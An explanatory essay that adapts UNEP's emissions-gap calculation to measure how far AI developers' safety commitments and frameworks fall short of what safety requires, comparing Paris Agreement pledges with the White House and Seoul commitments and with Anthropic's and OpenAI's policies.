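# Measuring the gap between AI safety commitments and practice with the emissions-gap method

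## Climate pledges and AI safety commitments

The emissions gap is the difference between the greenhouse gases the world would emit if every country kept its climate pledge and the amount consistent with a temperature goal. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) has published an estimate every year since 2010, which government delegates use in climate negotiations. Companies that develop advanced AI have also publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities and limit the harm those models can do. Nobody appears to publish a yearly figure for how far those promises fall short of what safety requires, or how far the companies fall short of their promises. The idea for such a figure comes from climate policy, where governments have made, revised and compared voluntary pledges since around 2010.

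### The Paris Agreement and the emissions gap

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the main treaty on climate change, on 12 December 2015. It had 194 parties in January 2026, according to *The Paris Agreement*, a guide from the UN's climate convention (UNFCCC). The parties aim to keep the average global temperature well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels, and to try to limit the rise to 1.5°C. Each government decides how much to contribute and states this in a nationally determined contribution (NDC), a climate pledge that it renews every five years. Each NDC should go further than the one before, according to the UNFCCC's *Key aspects of the Paris Agreement*.

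A country must submit a nationally determined contribution (NDC) and pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving it, but it has no legal duty to succeed. In *Paris Agreement*, the legal scholar Bodansky (2021) calls this a middle way between two earlier arrangements. Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, developed countries negotiated binding limits on their emissions, and few were later willing to accept more. Under the 2009 Copenhagen Accord, countries chose their own pledges, some too vague for other governments to understand. The Paris negotiators kept self-chosen pledges, but they also agreed in 2014, a year before the treaty, on the information a country should give to make its pledge clear to others.

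Countries are not legally bound to meet their NDCs, so the treaty depends on transparency. Governments report every two years on their emissions and their progress towards their NDCs. Technical experts and other governments review the reports. Every five years, all the parties assess their collective progress, and each is supposed to use the result when it writes its next pledge.

None of this regularly shows whether the commitments add up to enough to meet the goal. Alcamo, Olhoff and Höhne (2025), in *Impact of scientific research on the international climate regime*, trace this question to the 2010 climate conference in Cancun, where countries agreed on a temperature limit and separately formalised a set of voluntary pledges. Nothing tied the pledges to the limit, so every pledge could be sincere and together they could still allow too much warming. The Paris Agreement has the same weakness,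 and its stocktakes happen only every five years.

UNEP's Emissions Gap Report compares the global emissions expected if countries deliver their current pledges with the emissions that would keep warming within the agreed limits. If the two match, the pledges are in principle sufficient, but so far they have not matched. In October 2026, UNEP estimated that current pledges would cut emissions by 11–15% from 2025 levels by 2035, compared with the 45% needed for the mildest overshoot of 1.5°C, as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reported.

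### What AI developers have promised

The first broad set of AI safety promises dates from July 2023, when seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed in September, among them Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined later. The text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight commitments. The companies undertook to:

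- test models by "red-teaming", in which people inside and outside the company try to provoke harmful behaviour, with attention to biological, chemical, cyber and societal risks;
- work towards sharing information with governments and one another about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against hackers and insiders;
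- give outsiders an incentive to find and report flaws;
- develop watermarks or similar tools that show when AI has generated a sound or image;
- publish reports on the capabilities, limits and proper uses of significant new models;
- prioritise research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy;
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer detection.

Some of these commitments are much easier to check than others. The promise to publish reports is fairly concrete because the text lists what a report should contain: the safety evaluations conducted, significant limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial tests. Developers now publish much of this in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. But there is no obvious point at which a company has broken a promise to "prioritize" research. Commitments that mention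 particular models cover only those more powerful than anything on the market in mid-2023, when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were the leading examples. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

The second set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* announced that sixteen companies had agreed to them, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. More companies signed over the following months, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records the last update to the list in February 2025. The signatories reaffirmed most of the White House text and made a new promise to each publish a safety framework in time for the next summit, in France in February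 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy on how it will identify, test for and limit severe risks from its models.

The Seoul text specifies what a framework should cover. A company should assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. It should set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how it chose them, and say how it will keep risks below them. If safeguards cannot keep risks below the thresholds, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model. It also promises to be open about how it carries out these commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. It should still share the more sensitive details with trusted bodies such as its home government.

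The Seoul commitments closely resemble the Paris Agreement. Under both, each participant must publish a pledge but decides what it contains. The governments at Paris also agreed on a temperature goal, whereas the Seoul signatories agreed on nothing equivalent. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", so there is no shared limit against which to compare the combined pledges.

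### How a safety framework works

Several companies started publishing frameworks in September 2023, before Seoul. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The frameworks set out how a developer will evaluate its models for severe risks, and how it will respond with information security, safeguards on the released product and internal accountability. METR counted published frameworks from twelve of the twenty companies that had by then signed up, at Seoul or afterwards. An undated list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes six signatories without a framework, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, though some may have published one since.

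Most frameworks require the developer to have stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a capability threshold, which is a defined level of dangerous ability. One such threshold is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon. The developer tests for this ability before release and, if the model has crossed the threshold, adds safeguards. These might include filters that block dangerous requests and stronger protection of the weights, to stop a thief from running the model without the filters.

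Developers have already had to act on this rule. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices in this way. The companies chose caution even though the tests had not shown that the models crossed the threshold. This approach depends heavily on how much doubt a developer thinks is enough, so two developers with identical test results could both follow their frameworks and do different things.

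The wording of the frameworks also leaves room for interpretation. Climate negotiators had much the same problem with the Copenhagen pledges. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines discretionary language as one of five patterns, along with missing inputs to risk management and changes to commitments over time.

Changes over time matter most for measuring a gap. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, up to version 3.4, with five of them from 2026. The Seoul text allows a company to revise its approach if it is open about the change and gives its reasons. It has no counterpart to the Paris expectation that each pledge should improve on the last. That expectation is not a strict legal duty either, but it gives critics a basis for criticism when a country weakens its NDC. An assessor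 of AI commitments would have to decide which version of a framework counts, and what to do when a developer drops a promise shortly before it falls due.

### Which promises have law behind them

Most risk management in AI remains voluntary, though Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices by law. Safety frameworks are the clearest example, since California's SB 53, a 2025 statute, requires large frontier developers to publish one and comply with it. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to manage risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice offers one way to comply.

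AI law can be stricter than climate law about keeping commitments. A developer that departs from its own framework may be breaking Californian law, whereas a country can miss its NDC without violating the Paris Agreement. But much of the White House list has no legal backing in either instrument, including the promises to prioritise research on societal risks and to build AI for medicine and the climate.

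### Three gaps

People who complain that an AI company is not doing enough may mean that it promised too little, that it broke its promise, or that it kept its promise in a way nobody outside can confirm. Similarly, suppose that health guidance calls for staff at a public swimming pool to test the water twelve times a day. The managers promise eight tests, the staff carry out five, and the log on the wall, which is all that swimmers can see, shows two.

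| Gap | Distance between | At the pool | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition gap | what is promised and the required level | 12 − 8 = 4 tests | The framework calls for weaker safeguards than the risk requires |
| Implementation gap | what is promised and what is done, or projected to be done | 8 − 5 = 3 tests | The developer releases a model without a test that its framework calls for |
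| Disclosure gap | what is done and what outsiders can see | 5 − 2 = 3 tests | The developer runs the test but leaves it out of the system card |

UNEP's emissions gap is an ambition gap, since it assumes that countries fulfil their pledges. Climate Action Tracker's *Emissions Gaps* reports both a "target gap", the shortfall that would remain if every country met its pledges, and an "implementation gap", which is based on governments' current policies.

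The pool example also shows why reporting any of the three alone is risky. A swimmer who compares the log with the promise will count six missing tests, but cannot tell that staff did three of them without recording them. Most outside assessments of AI developers likewise measure the implementation and disclosure gaps together, and the two are hard to separate unless the developer opens its records. The comparison can also undercount missed tests, if staff log tests they never did.

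A small implementation gap also doesn't mean the water is clean. The managers could close the gap by cutting their promise from eight tests to five. The staff's work would not change, and the ambition gap would grow from four tests to seven. An AI developer does the same thing when it rewrites its framework to match its current conduct, so an assessor needs a required level that the developer does not set.

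Nobody seems to have published a proposal to apply the emissions-gap method to AI safety commitments. The version in the following sections therefore combines existing work done for other purposes. The arithmetic comes from UNEP. Evidence of conduct comes from studies such as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scored sixteen companies against the eight commitments of 2023. The closest existing measure of a gap is in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which measures how far the median framework falls below a ceiling set by the developers' peers. Because that ceiling reflects what companies have already been willing to write down, a framework could reach it and still leave the risk too high.

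## How the UN calculates the emissions gap

UNEP's calculation has four steps. Researchers estimate how much greenhouse gas the world emits now. They project emissions to a future year, usually 2030 or 2035, under different assumptions about what governments will do. They work out how much the world could emit in that year and still meet a temperature goal. Then they subtract that amount from each projection.

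Researchers measure every quantity in gigatonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (GtCO2e, or Gt for short). A gigatonne is a billion tonnes. They convert methane, nitrous oxide and fluorinated gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would have a comparable warming effect over 100 years. Methane would count for much more over 20 years, because it breaks down in about a decade. A shared convention lets researchers add emissions from a coal plant in India and a cattle ranch in Brazil to the same total. Calculating the gap is then a simple subtraction, with little to dispute except the assumptions behind the two numbers.

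### Estimating present emissions

UNEP estimates that the world emitted 58.4 Gt in 2025, plus or minus 5.5 Gt (more than 9%). It published the estimate in October 2026 in *The point of return*, its seventeenth gap report. The blog Desdemona Despair (2026) reposted text from the executive summary.

Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist at Imperial College London and a UNEP lead author, describes land-use emissions as highly uncertain and prone to swing from year to year. They depend on how much forest people clear and how much burns. In 2024, net carbon dioxide emissions from land use rose by 21%, which accounted for 53% of the increase in all emissions, according to UNEP's *排出ギャップ報告書 2025* (2025), a Japanese translation of the previous edition's executive summary. In 2025 they fell by about 0.5 Gt, partly because of a quieter wildfire season. That drop slightly outweighed a rise in fossil-fuel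 emissions, so total emissions fell by 0.1 Gt. UNEP declined to treat this as a change of direction because 0.1 Gt is far smaller than the uncertainty of 5.5 Gt.

Estimates for past years also change as statistics improve. UNEP revised its estimate of 2023 emissions down from 57.1 Gt in the 2024 edition to 56.2 Gt in the 2025 edition, and its estimate for 2024 up from 57.7 Gt in the 2025 edition to about 58.5 Gt in the 2026 edition. Comparing the headline totals of the 2025 and 2026 editions therefore gives a rise of 0.7 Gt between 2024 and 2025, while UNEP's like-for-like comparison shows a tiny fall.

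### Projecting emissions under policies and pledges

Several modelling groups project emissions forward, and UNEP combines their results in three main scenarios. Carbon Brief described them for the 2025 edition:

- Current policies: governments carry out only the policies they already have. The cut-off was November 2024, but the scenario also included the policy reversals that the United States had announced by September 2025.
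- Unconditional NDCs: governments also deliver every pledge that does not depend on outside support.
- Conditional NDCs: governments deliver those pledges and the ones that do depend on outside support, such as climate finance from richer countries.

The groups' estimates differ, so UNEP reports the median, or middle estimate, with a range around it. In the 2025 edition, the median for 2035 under current policies was 54 Gt, with a range of 52 to 62 Gt. At least one estimate was therefore far above the median, and an average would have given it more weight.

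A current-policies scenario forecasts what current policies will achieve, so it can change even when no government has passed a new law. Modellers had expected China's emissions to grow until 2030, but in 2025 they projected a peak around 2025 and then a fall of 0.3–1.4 Gt by 2030, mainly because renewable power was growing faster than demand for electricity. They raised their 2030 projection for the United States by 1 Gt, mainly because US policy had changed.

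The two pledge scenarios make a much simpler assumption, that governments do what they promised. In these scenarios, UNEP does not discount pledges for looking implausible.

To turn emissions into a temperature, the researchers have to extend each scenario to the end of the century. In one extension, governments continue with similar effort after 2035. In the most optimistic, they meet their conditional NDCs and then all their net-zero targets, which are promises to cut emissions until removals balance what remains. The researchers run the results through FaIR, a simple climate model. The modelling groups agree less about later years. Their estimates for current policies spanned 10 Gt for 2035 and 38 Gt (33 to 71 Gt) for 2050.

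### Missing, withdrawn and weak pledges

Any global "pledge" scenario has to include an emissions figure for every country, even those that have not pledged anything. Governments were supposed to submit new NDCs by February 2025. By UNEP's cut-off at the end of that September, only 64 parties had submitted or announced one, and 60 of these, accounting for 63% of global emissions, had set emissions targets for 2035. By the 2026 edition, about two thirds of countries had submitted new NDCs. For the rest, modellers have to assume, for example, that a country will continue its current policies or extend its older pledge.

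UNEP also has to decide when a pledge starts and stops counting. In 2025 it counted targets that China, the European Union and Turkey had announced but not yet formally submitted. It counted the US pledge too, because the country's withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would not take effect until January 2026, but it reported that leaving that pledge out would raise projected emissions by 2 Gt.

Meeting the conditional pledges as well as the unconditional ones narrowed the 2035 gap by only about 1 Gt. The difference was small partly because no major emitter had yet submitted a 2035 pledge with conditional elements.

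Weak pledges can make the pledge scenario's emissions total too high. Suppose that a country is on course to emit 5 Gt and promises to stay below 6 Gt. If modellers take the promise at face value, they add 1 Gt that nobody expects the country to emit. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) avoids this by using the emissions expected under current policies wherever a target is weaker than them. The problem arises in practice, because several G20 members' new targets for 2035 are no more ambitious than the emissions that UNEP already projects for them.

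The calculation leaves out much of what governments write in their pledges. Of the new NDCs in 2025, 73% included renewable energy targets and 29% included targets to phase down coal, but none set a target for producing less oil and gas. UNEP found that most also lacked clarity about finance, the path for each sector and implementation. Two countries that promise the same emissions in 2035 count equally, even if only one has a detailed plan.

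These choices may help explain why official totals differ. Six days after UNEP published its 2026 report, another UN report estimated that the latest pledges would cut emissions by 6% by 2035, according to Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026). UNEP's estimate was 11–15%. A different base year or set of countries could produce a difference this size.

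### Deriving the required level

Researchers work out the required level of emissions from a temperature limit. They use models of energy, land and the economy to produce hundreds of pathways, each a possible course of emissions over the century. They then use a climate model to estimate the probability that warming on each pathway will stay below a given temperature. UNEP groups the pathways that meet a limit with a stated probability, and takes their median emissions in 2030 or 2035 as the required level.

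The 2025 edition had 195 pathways with about a 66% chance of keeping warming below 2°C, and their median emissions for 2035 were 36 Gt. Another 50 pathways kept warming to about 1.5°C, with median emissions of 25 Gt in the same year.

The required emissions level depends on a judgement about how much risk to accept, as well as on the temperature limit and climate science. The 2°C pathways have a 66% chance of keeping peak warming to 1.8–1.9°C or lower. At 90% confidence, the peak could be as high as 2.2–2.4°C, so anyone who wanted that much certainty would conclude that the same pathways fail to meet the limit. The standard for 1.5°C was looser, requiring a 50% chance of being below 1.5°C in 2100 and at least a 33% chance of staying below it throughout the century.

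In 2026, UNEP replaced the pathways. Modellers had produced the old set between 2015 and 2020 and had assumed that emissions would start falling in about 2020, according to *Emissions Gap Report 2026*, an article on the German news site Cleanthinking (Jendrischik, 2026). Emissions kept rising, and by 2025 the world could no longer limit warming to 1.5°C with "no or limited" overshoot, meaning a temporary excess of less than 0.1°C.

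The new pathways begin with stringent cuts from 2025. UNEP now measures the gap against the lowest 1.5°C overshoot scenario it considers still available. Under this scenario, warming has a 66% chance of peaking no higher than 1.7–1.8°C and around a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. That return would require removing roughly 320 Gt of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere over the century, and UNEP is not sure this is possible.

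Deciding what counts as "available" is another judgement. According to Rogelj, the researchers limited how fast the pathways could expand wind, solar, hydro and nuclear power and underground carbon dioxide storage in the near term, to match current trends and projects already planned or under way. Other limits protect biodiversity and food security. The limits on expansion are a sensible way to keep the pathways realistic, but they also make the required level depend partly on what people have done so far. If governments and companies build slowly now, researchers will judge less to be feasible, and the level they call "required" will allow more emissions.

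### Adding the two shortfalls

Call projected emissions under current policies P, emissions under fully delivered NDCs N, and the required level R. The implementation gap is P − N and the emissions gap is N − R. Together they make up the whole distance between where the world is heading and where it needs to be:

(P − N) + (N − R) = P − R

The 2025 edition has all the figures needed to work this through for 2035. They include the US pledge.

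| Scenario | Projected emissions in 2035 (Gt) | Gap to below 2°C (Gt) | Gap to about 1.5°C (Gt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policies | 54 (52–62) | 19 (17–26) | 30 (28–37) |
| Unconditional NDCs | 48 (46–52) | 12 (10–16) | 23 (21–27) |
| Conditional NDCs | 46 (45–49) | 11 (9–13) | 22 (20–24) |

Fully delivering conditional NDCs would cut 2035 emissions from 54 Gt under current policies to 46 Gt, a saving of 8 Gt. Emissions would still be 22 Gt above the 1.5°C pathway, so the total shortfall is 30 Gt. (Subtracting the pathway level of 25 Gt from 46 gives 21 because the figures are rounded.) Keeping every pledge would therefore close little more than a quarter of the 2035 shortfall, and the rest remains because the pledges are too weak.

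N cancels out of the sum because it is added in one gap and subtracted in the other. Pledges alone therefore cannot change the total shortfall, only how it divides between the two gaps. If governments promise deeper cuts without changing their policies, the emissions gap shrinks and the implementation gap grows by the same amount.

The United States is an example of the reverse. UNEP's 2025 estimate of the global implementation gap for 2030 was about 2 Gt larger than its estimate a year earlier, because US policy had moved further away from the US pledge. Carbon Brief reported that the country's formal withdrawal, which cancels that pledge, would then take about 2 Gt off the implementation gap and add about 2 Gt to the emissions gap. The pool managers who cut their promise from eight tests to five would shrink their gap in the same way.

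### The 2026 gap

The headline figures in *The point of return* are a pledged cut of 11–15% by 2035 and a required cut of 45%. The 15% cut, which corresponds to the conditional pledges, leaves 58.4 × 0.85 = 49.6 Gt. The required cut leaves 58.4 × 0.55 = 32.1 Gt. The difference is 17.5 Gt, but UNEP published a gap of 16 Gt.

Rounding is not enough to explain this. Even with the percentages rounded in the most favourable direction, the difference would be 16.9 Gt. Other published figures help to locate the problem:

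- UNEP calculated that the gap to its old 1.5°C pathway would have been 25 Gt. That pathway allowed 25 Gt of emissions in 2035, so emissions under the conditional pledges must be about 50 Gt. This agrees with the 49.6 Gt from the quick calculation.
- Jendrischik gives the distance between the old and new pathways in 2035 as 9 Gt, which puts the new required level at about 34 Gt. Subtracting 34 from 50 gives the published 16 Gt.
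- The updated 2°C scenario requires a cut of 24%, or 44.4 Gt of remaining emissions. The quick calculation gives a gap of 5.3 Gt against a published 6 Gt, and rounding can account for that.

So the mismatch is in the required level for 1.5°C, which is about 34 Gt in the published gap but 32 Gt if the 45% cut is applied to 2025 emissions of 58.4 Gt. The most likely reason is that the 45% and the 34 Gt are separate medians. Each modelled pathway has its own starting level in 2025, so the pathway with the median cut may not have the median end point. For example, three pathways might go from 58 to 34 Gt, from 60 to 33 Gt and from 66 to 36 Gt. Their cuts are about 41%, 45% and 45.5%, so the median cut of 45% comes from the second pathway, while the median end point of 34 Gt comes from the first. This explanation is an inference from the published numbers, and the modellers may have had another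 reason. The missing 1.5 Gt is small beside the uncertainty in the rest of the calculation.

### What the ranges mean

A range in the gap report can reflect a measurement problem, a disagreement between modellers or a choice between different routes to the same goal. Better data would narrow a range caused by a measurement problem, but it would not settle which route governments should take.

| Quantity | Central figure | Range or odds | Where the uncertainty comes from |
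|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 2025 | 58.4 Gt | ±5.5 Gt | Imperfect measurement, especially of land use |
| Emissions in 2035 under current policies (2025 edition) | 54 Gt | 52–62 Gt | Different projections from different modelling groups |
| Cut required by 2035 for the lowest 1.5°C overshoot | 45% | 30–60% | Different modelled routes to a similar temperature |
| Warming by 2100 under current policies (2026 edition) | 2.8°C | About a one in three chance of exceeding it, and a one in ten chance of exceeding 3.4°C | Largely the climate's uncertain response to emissions |

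In practice, the required cut has the widest range of these. A 30% cut from 2025 levels would leave emissions of about 41 Gt, while a 60% cut would leave about 23 Gt. Emissions under the conditional pledges would be 50 Gt, so the shortfall could be from about 9 to 27 Gt. Readers can be confident that the pledges fall short of the 1.5°C scenario, but much less confident about the size of the shortfall.

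For 2°C, it is less certain that there will be any shortfall in 2035. The central estimate of the required cut is 24%, but the range runs from 9% to 51%, and the pledged cut of 11–15% is near the bottom of that range. Some 2°C pathways require no larger cut by 2035 than governments have pledged, presumably because they rely on steeper cuts later.

UNEP's published ranges can make the gap look more precise than it is. In the 2025 edition, the gap between conditional NDCs and the 1.5°C pathway was 22 Gt, with a range of 20 to 24 Gt. Subtracting the median pathway's 25 Gt from projected emissions of 45 to 49 Gt gives those limits. The range therefore covers disagreement about what the pledges will deliver but not the spread among pathways, which ran from 20 to 27 Gt. Including both would have widened the range to 18 to 29 Gt.

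Experts on AI risk disagree about how much safety is enough at least as much as climate modellers disagree about emissions pathways. An AI gap report that gave a single required level of safety, and a range only for developers' conduct, would leave out the larger uncertainty.

### The implementation gap among G20 members

UNEP looks most closely at the G20, a group of large economies whose members, excluding the African Union, produced 76% of global emissions in 2025. In the 2025 edition, UNEP estimated that their combined emissions in 2030 would be 2 Gt higher under current policies than under their unconditional NDCs. Including the conditional pledges increased this difference by another 0.5 Gt.

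The G20's 2 Gt gap is a net figure, so it understates how far some members will miss their targets. Other members will emit less than their weak targets allow, and a simple sum offsets the misses with this surplus. For example, if one country misses its target by 3 Gt and another beats a generous target by 1 Gt, the net gap is 2 Gt, even though the first country is 3 Gt over its target. When UNEP adjusted for this overachievement, the G20 gap rose to 3–4 Gt.

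In the same edition, UNEP judged that seven G20 members were on course to meet their unconditional 2030 targets with current policies, and that nine were off track or uncertain. It counted France, Germany and Italy only as part of the European Union. Such judgments depend on how analysts treat a range of projections. NewClimate Institute's *Progress of major emitters towards climate targets 2025 update* (2025) classes a country as off track only if the full range of its projected emissions lies above its target. By this test, nine of the 25 countries in the study were off track, including Brazil, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. A looser test, such as whether the middle of the range lies above the target, could raise that number but not lower it.

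A country can be on track to meet its pledge without making much effort. In October 2026, Rogelj wrote that countries on track for their pledges typically had unambitious targets, which allowed much higher emissions than current trends would produce. Carbon Brief identified Turkey and Russia as likely to cut emissions faster than they had promised, and the UK and Canada as likely to fall short. Ranking countries by whether they kept their promises would therefore put Russia above the UK. Scoring AI developers only on whether they had followed their own frameworks would create the same problem, because a framework that requires almost nothing is the easiest to follow.

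### How the gap can change when conduct does not

Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, the published gap for 2035 between conditional NDCs and the 1.5°C benchmark fell from 22 Gt to 16 Gt because the newer edition used a benchmark that allows 9 Gt more emissions. Against the old benchmark, the gap would have grown by 3 Gt to 25 Gt, so the fall of more than a quarter does not show that governments made progress.

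Renewable Matter's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* attributes the worse projections to the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to revised estimates of past emissions, so most of the deterioration had little to do with burning more fuel. It adds that new NDCs had a negligible effect on expected warming. UNEP had already calculated in 2025 that removing the US pledge would add 2 Gt to the gap.

Rogelj warned that the smaller gap was not a sign of progress, because the benchmark had worsened. Warming would have peaked at 1.6°C on the earlier pathways, compared with 1.7–1.8°C on the new ones. Projected warming this century with full delivery of NDCs also rose, from 2.3–2.5°C in the 2025 edition to 2.6°C in the 2026 edition. In the most optimistic scenario, it rose from 1.9°C to 2.1°C.

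UNEP had good reason to change the benchmark. The world would have to cut emissions by about 8% a year for ten years to get from 58.4 Gt to the old level of 25 Gt by 2035, and a target that nobody believes in gives governments little help in planning. The new benchmark is still difficult to meet. It requires average cuts of 5.7% a year, whereas the old one required 5.0% when modellers produced it. Because of delay, the world now has to cut emissions faster to reach a worse outcome. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) already included a scenario of rapid action from 2025, with a temporary overshoot of about 0.3°C, alongside the older benchmark.

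A standard that loosens whenever people fail to meet it has a serious drawback. If UNEP had published only the 16 Gt figure, about five years of missed cuts would have looked like an improvement. It limited the damage by also publishing the 25 Gt figure, which showed readers the effect of changing the benchmark. A required level for AI safety could slip in the same way. If assessors defined it as the safest practice that developers can still adopt before their next models arrive, each year of neglected security or testing would reduce what developers could still achieve in time, and the reported gap would narrow without anyone becoming safer.

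Changes in method can have a similar effect. Projected warming fell by about 0.3°C between the 2024 and 2025 editions. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributes about 0.2°C of that fall to new pledges and updated policy projections, and the remaining 0.1°C to methodological updates. The US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement was expected to cancel another 0.1°C, leaving only about 0.1°C attributable to governments' pledges and policies.

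The gaps in tonnes also changed for technical reasons. The 2030 gap shrank by about 2 Gt for unconditional NDCs and 1 Gt for conditional ones because the modelling groups had updated their emissions trends and methods, not because countries had set stronger 2030 targets. For 2035, new targets and policy projections accounted for most of the reduction, but updated trends and methods contributed 1–2 Gt.

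A change of base year can mislead readers. In 2025, UNEP compared pledged cuts of up to 15% with a required 55%, both relative to 2019. In 2026, it compared pledged cuts of up to 15% with a required 45%, both relative to 2025. A reader who compares only the percentages will think the world moved ten points closer to its goal. A proper comparison requires converting both sets of figures to tonnes and using the same benchmark for both.

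UNEP's readers can undo most of these changes because the report gives the size of each one. Reporting this would be even more important for AI, where developers revise their frameworks several times a year and evaluators replace tests as soon as they become too easy for the models. Each time, the publisher of an AI gap would need to recalculate the previous year's figure with the new tests and the new required level, and print it next to the original figure.

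## Unconditional and conditional safety commitments

To include an NDC in its pledge scenarios, UNEP needs to know how much the country has promised to emit and whether the promise depends on outside support. A safety framework takes more work to assess because it contains many separate promises, some of which apply only once a model reaches a certain ability or a rival or government acts. An assessor would have to read each framework clause by clause and record what each promise depends on.

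### Four kinds of clause

Most clauses fall into one of four kinds:

- unconditional clauses, which apply whatever happens;
- threshold clauses, which apply once a model reaches a capability threshold;
- competitor clauses, which depend on what other developers do;
- agreement clauses, which depend on government action or on a deal among companies or countries.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, and version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contain examples of all four.

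| The clause depends on | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months | Test every new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before deployment |
| A capability threshold | Get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model able to automate AI research | Halt further development of a model with "Critical" capability until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
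| Competitors | Delay development if Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained | May lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Government or an agreement | Recommended protection against theft by rival developers, which would be unnecessary if a common safety regime covered them | Tighten safeguards against nuclear risks in consultation with the US government |

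The assessor has to check that a clause is a promise before sorting it as unconditional or conditional. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security, alignment and other safety work, which the company describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. These goals don't depend on what rivals do, but Anthropic can miss one without breaking a promise, as long as it reports the miss. The policy also distinguishes what Anthropic "will" do from what it "expects" to do. For example, Anthropic will maintain its present protections against help with known chemical and biological weapons, but it only expects to keep meeting the standard it recommends to the whole industry.

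Some clauses have more than one condition. Anthropic has two clauses that can force a delay depending on what its competitors do, but both apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress has doubled in speed and AI is plausibly the reason.

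A few promises depend mainly on the developer's own judgment. OpenAI promises to have outsiders test a model's dangerous capabilities if it decides that the model warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". An assessor could hardly count this as more than a promise to consider outside testing.

The developer usually also decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group weighs test results and other evidence, then makes a recommendation that the company's leadership can reject. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. The index grades nine developers and is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks. By contrast, when an NDC depends on foreign finance, the governments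 that would provide the money know whether they have paid.

### Conditions that remove an obligation

A conditional NDC usually adds effort beyond the unconditional pledge. If the outside support it depends on never arrives, the unconditional pledge still stands, so unconditional pledges set a minimum for what governments have promised.

OpenAI's competitor clause works in the opposite direction. OpenAI starts with a full set of obligations and may reduce them if a rival releases a model that reaches either of OpenAI's capability thresholds (High or, above it, Critical) without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

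OpenAI's reason is that a rival's unprotected model would raise the risk to everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. Someone who wanted help with a weapon could use the rival's model instead. This argument is reasonable if the two models are equally capable and easy to obtain. It is weaker if OpenAI's model is better or has many more users, because lowering its safeguards would then give dangerous help to people who would not otherwise have found it.

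The clause also has no fixed minimum. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could stay "more protective" with very few. The other limit is OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk, and the more harm the rival's model already makes possible, the easier it is to conclude that a little more would make no difference. If several developers adopted the same clause, each could reduce its safeguards to just above the level of the weakest developer. OpenAI included the "more protective" rule to prevent such a race to the bottom, but the rule only ensures that OpenAI's safeguards are not the weakest.

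Anthropic's competitor clauses resemble conditional NDCs more closely, since they add obligations in favourable circumstances. They cover two situations in which Anthropic must delay a highly capable model, but there is also a third possible situation:

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
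| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed those competitors' protection, and delay until it can |
| At least one competitor is close and cannot make a strong safety argument | No required delay |

The third row follows from the other two and describes the situation that worries people most, a close race with a careless rival. Anthropic could still pause in that situation and would "strongly consider" doing so. It also acknowledges that it will often not know which situation applies. If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic is also to make a significant effort to match it, but this does not necessarily require a delay.

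### A lower and an upper reading

Because conditions can add or remove obligations, an assessor should calculate each developer's promise twice, with an upper reading in which every condition turns out in the way that demands most of the developer and a lower reading in which every condition turns out in the way that demands least. UNEP does the same for countries with its two pledge scenarios, although its conditional scenario is always the more demanding one.

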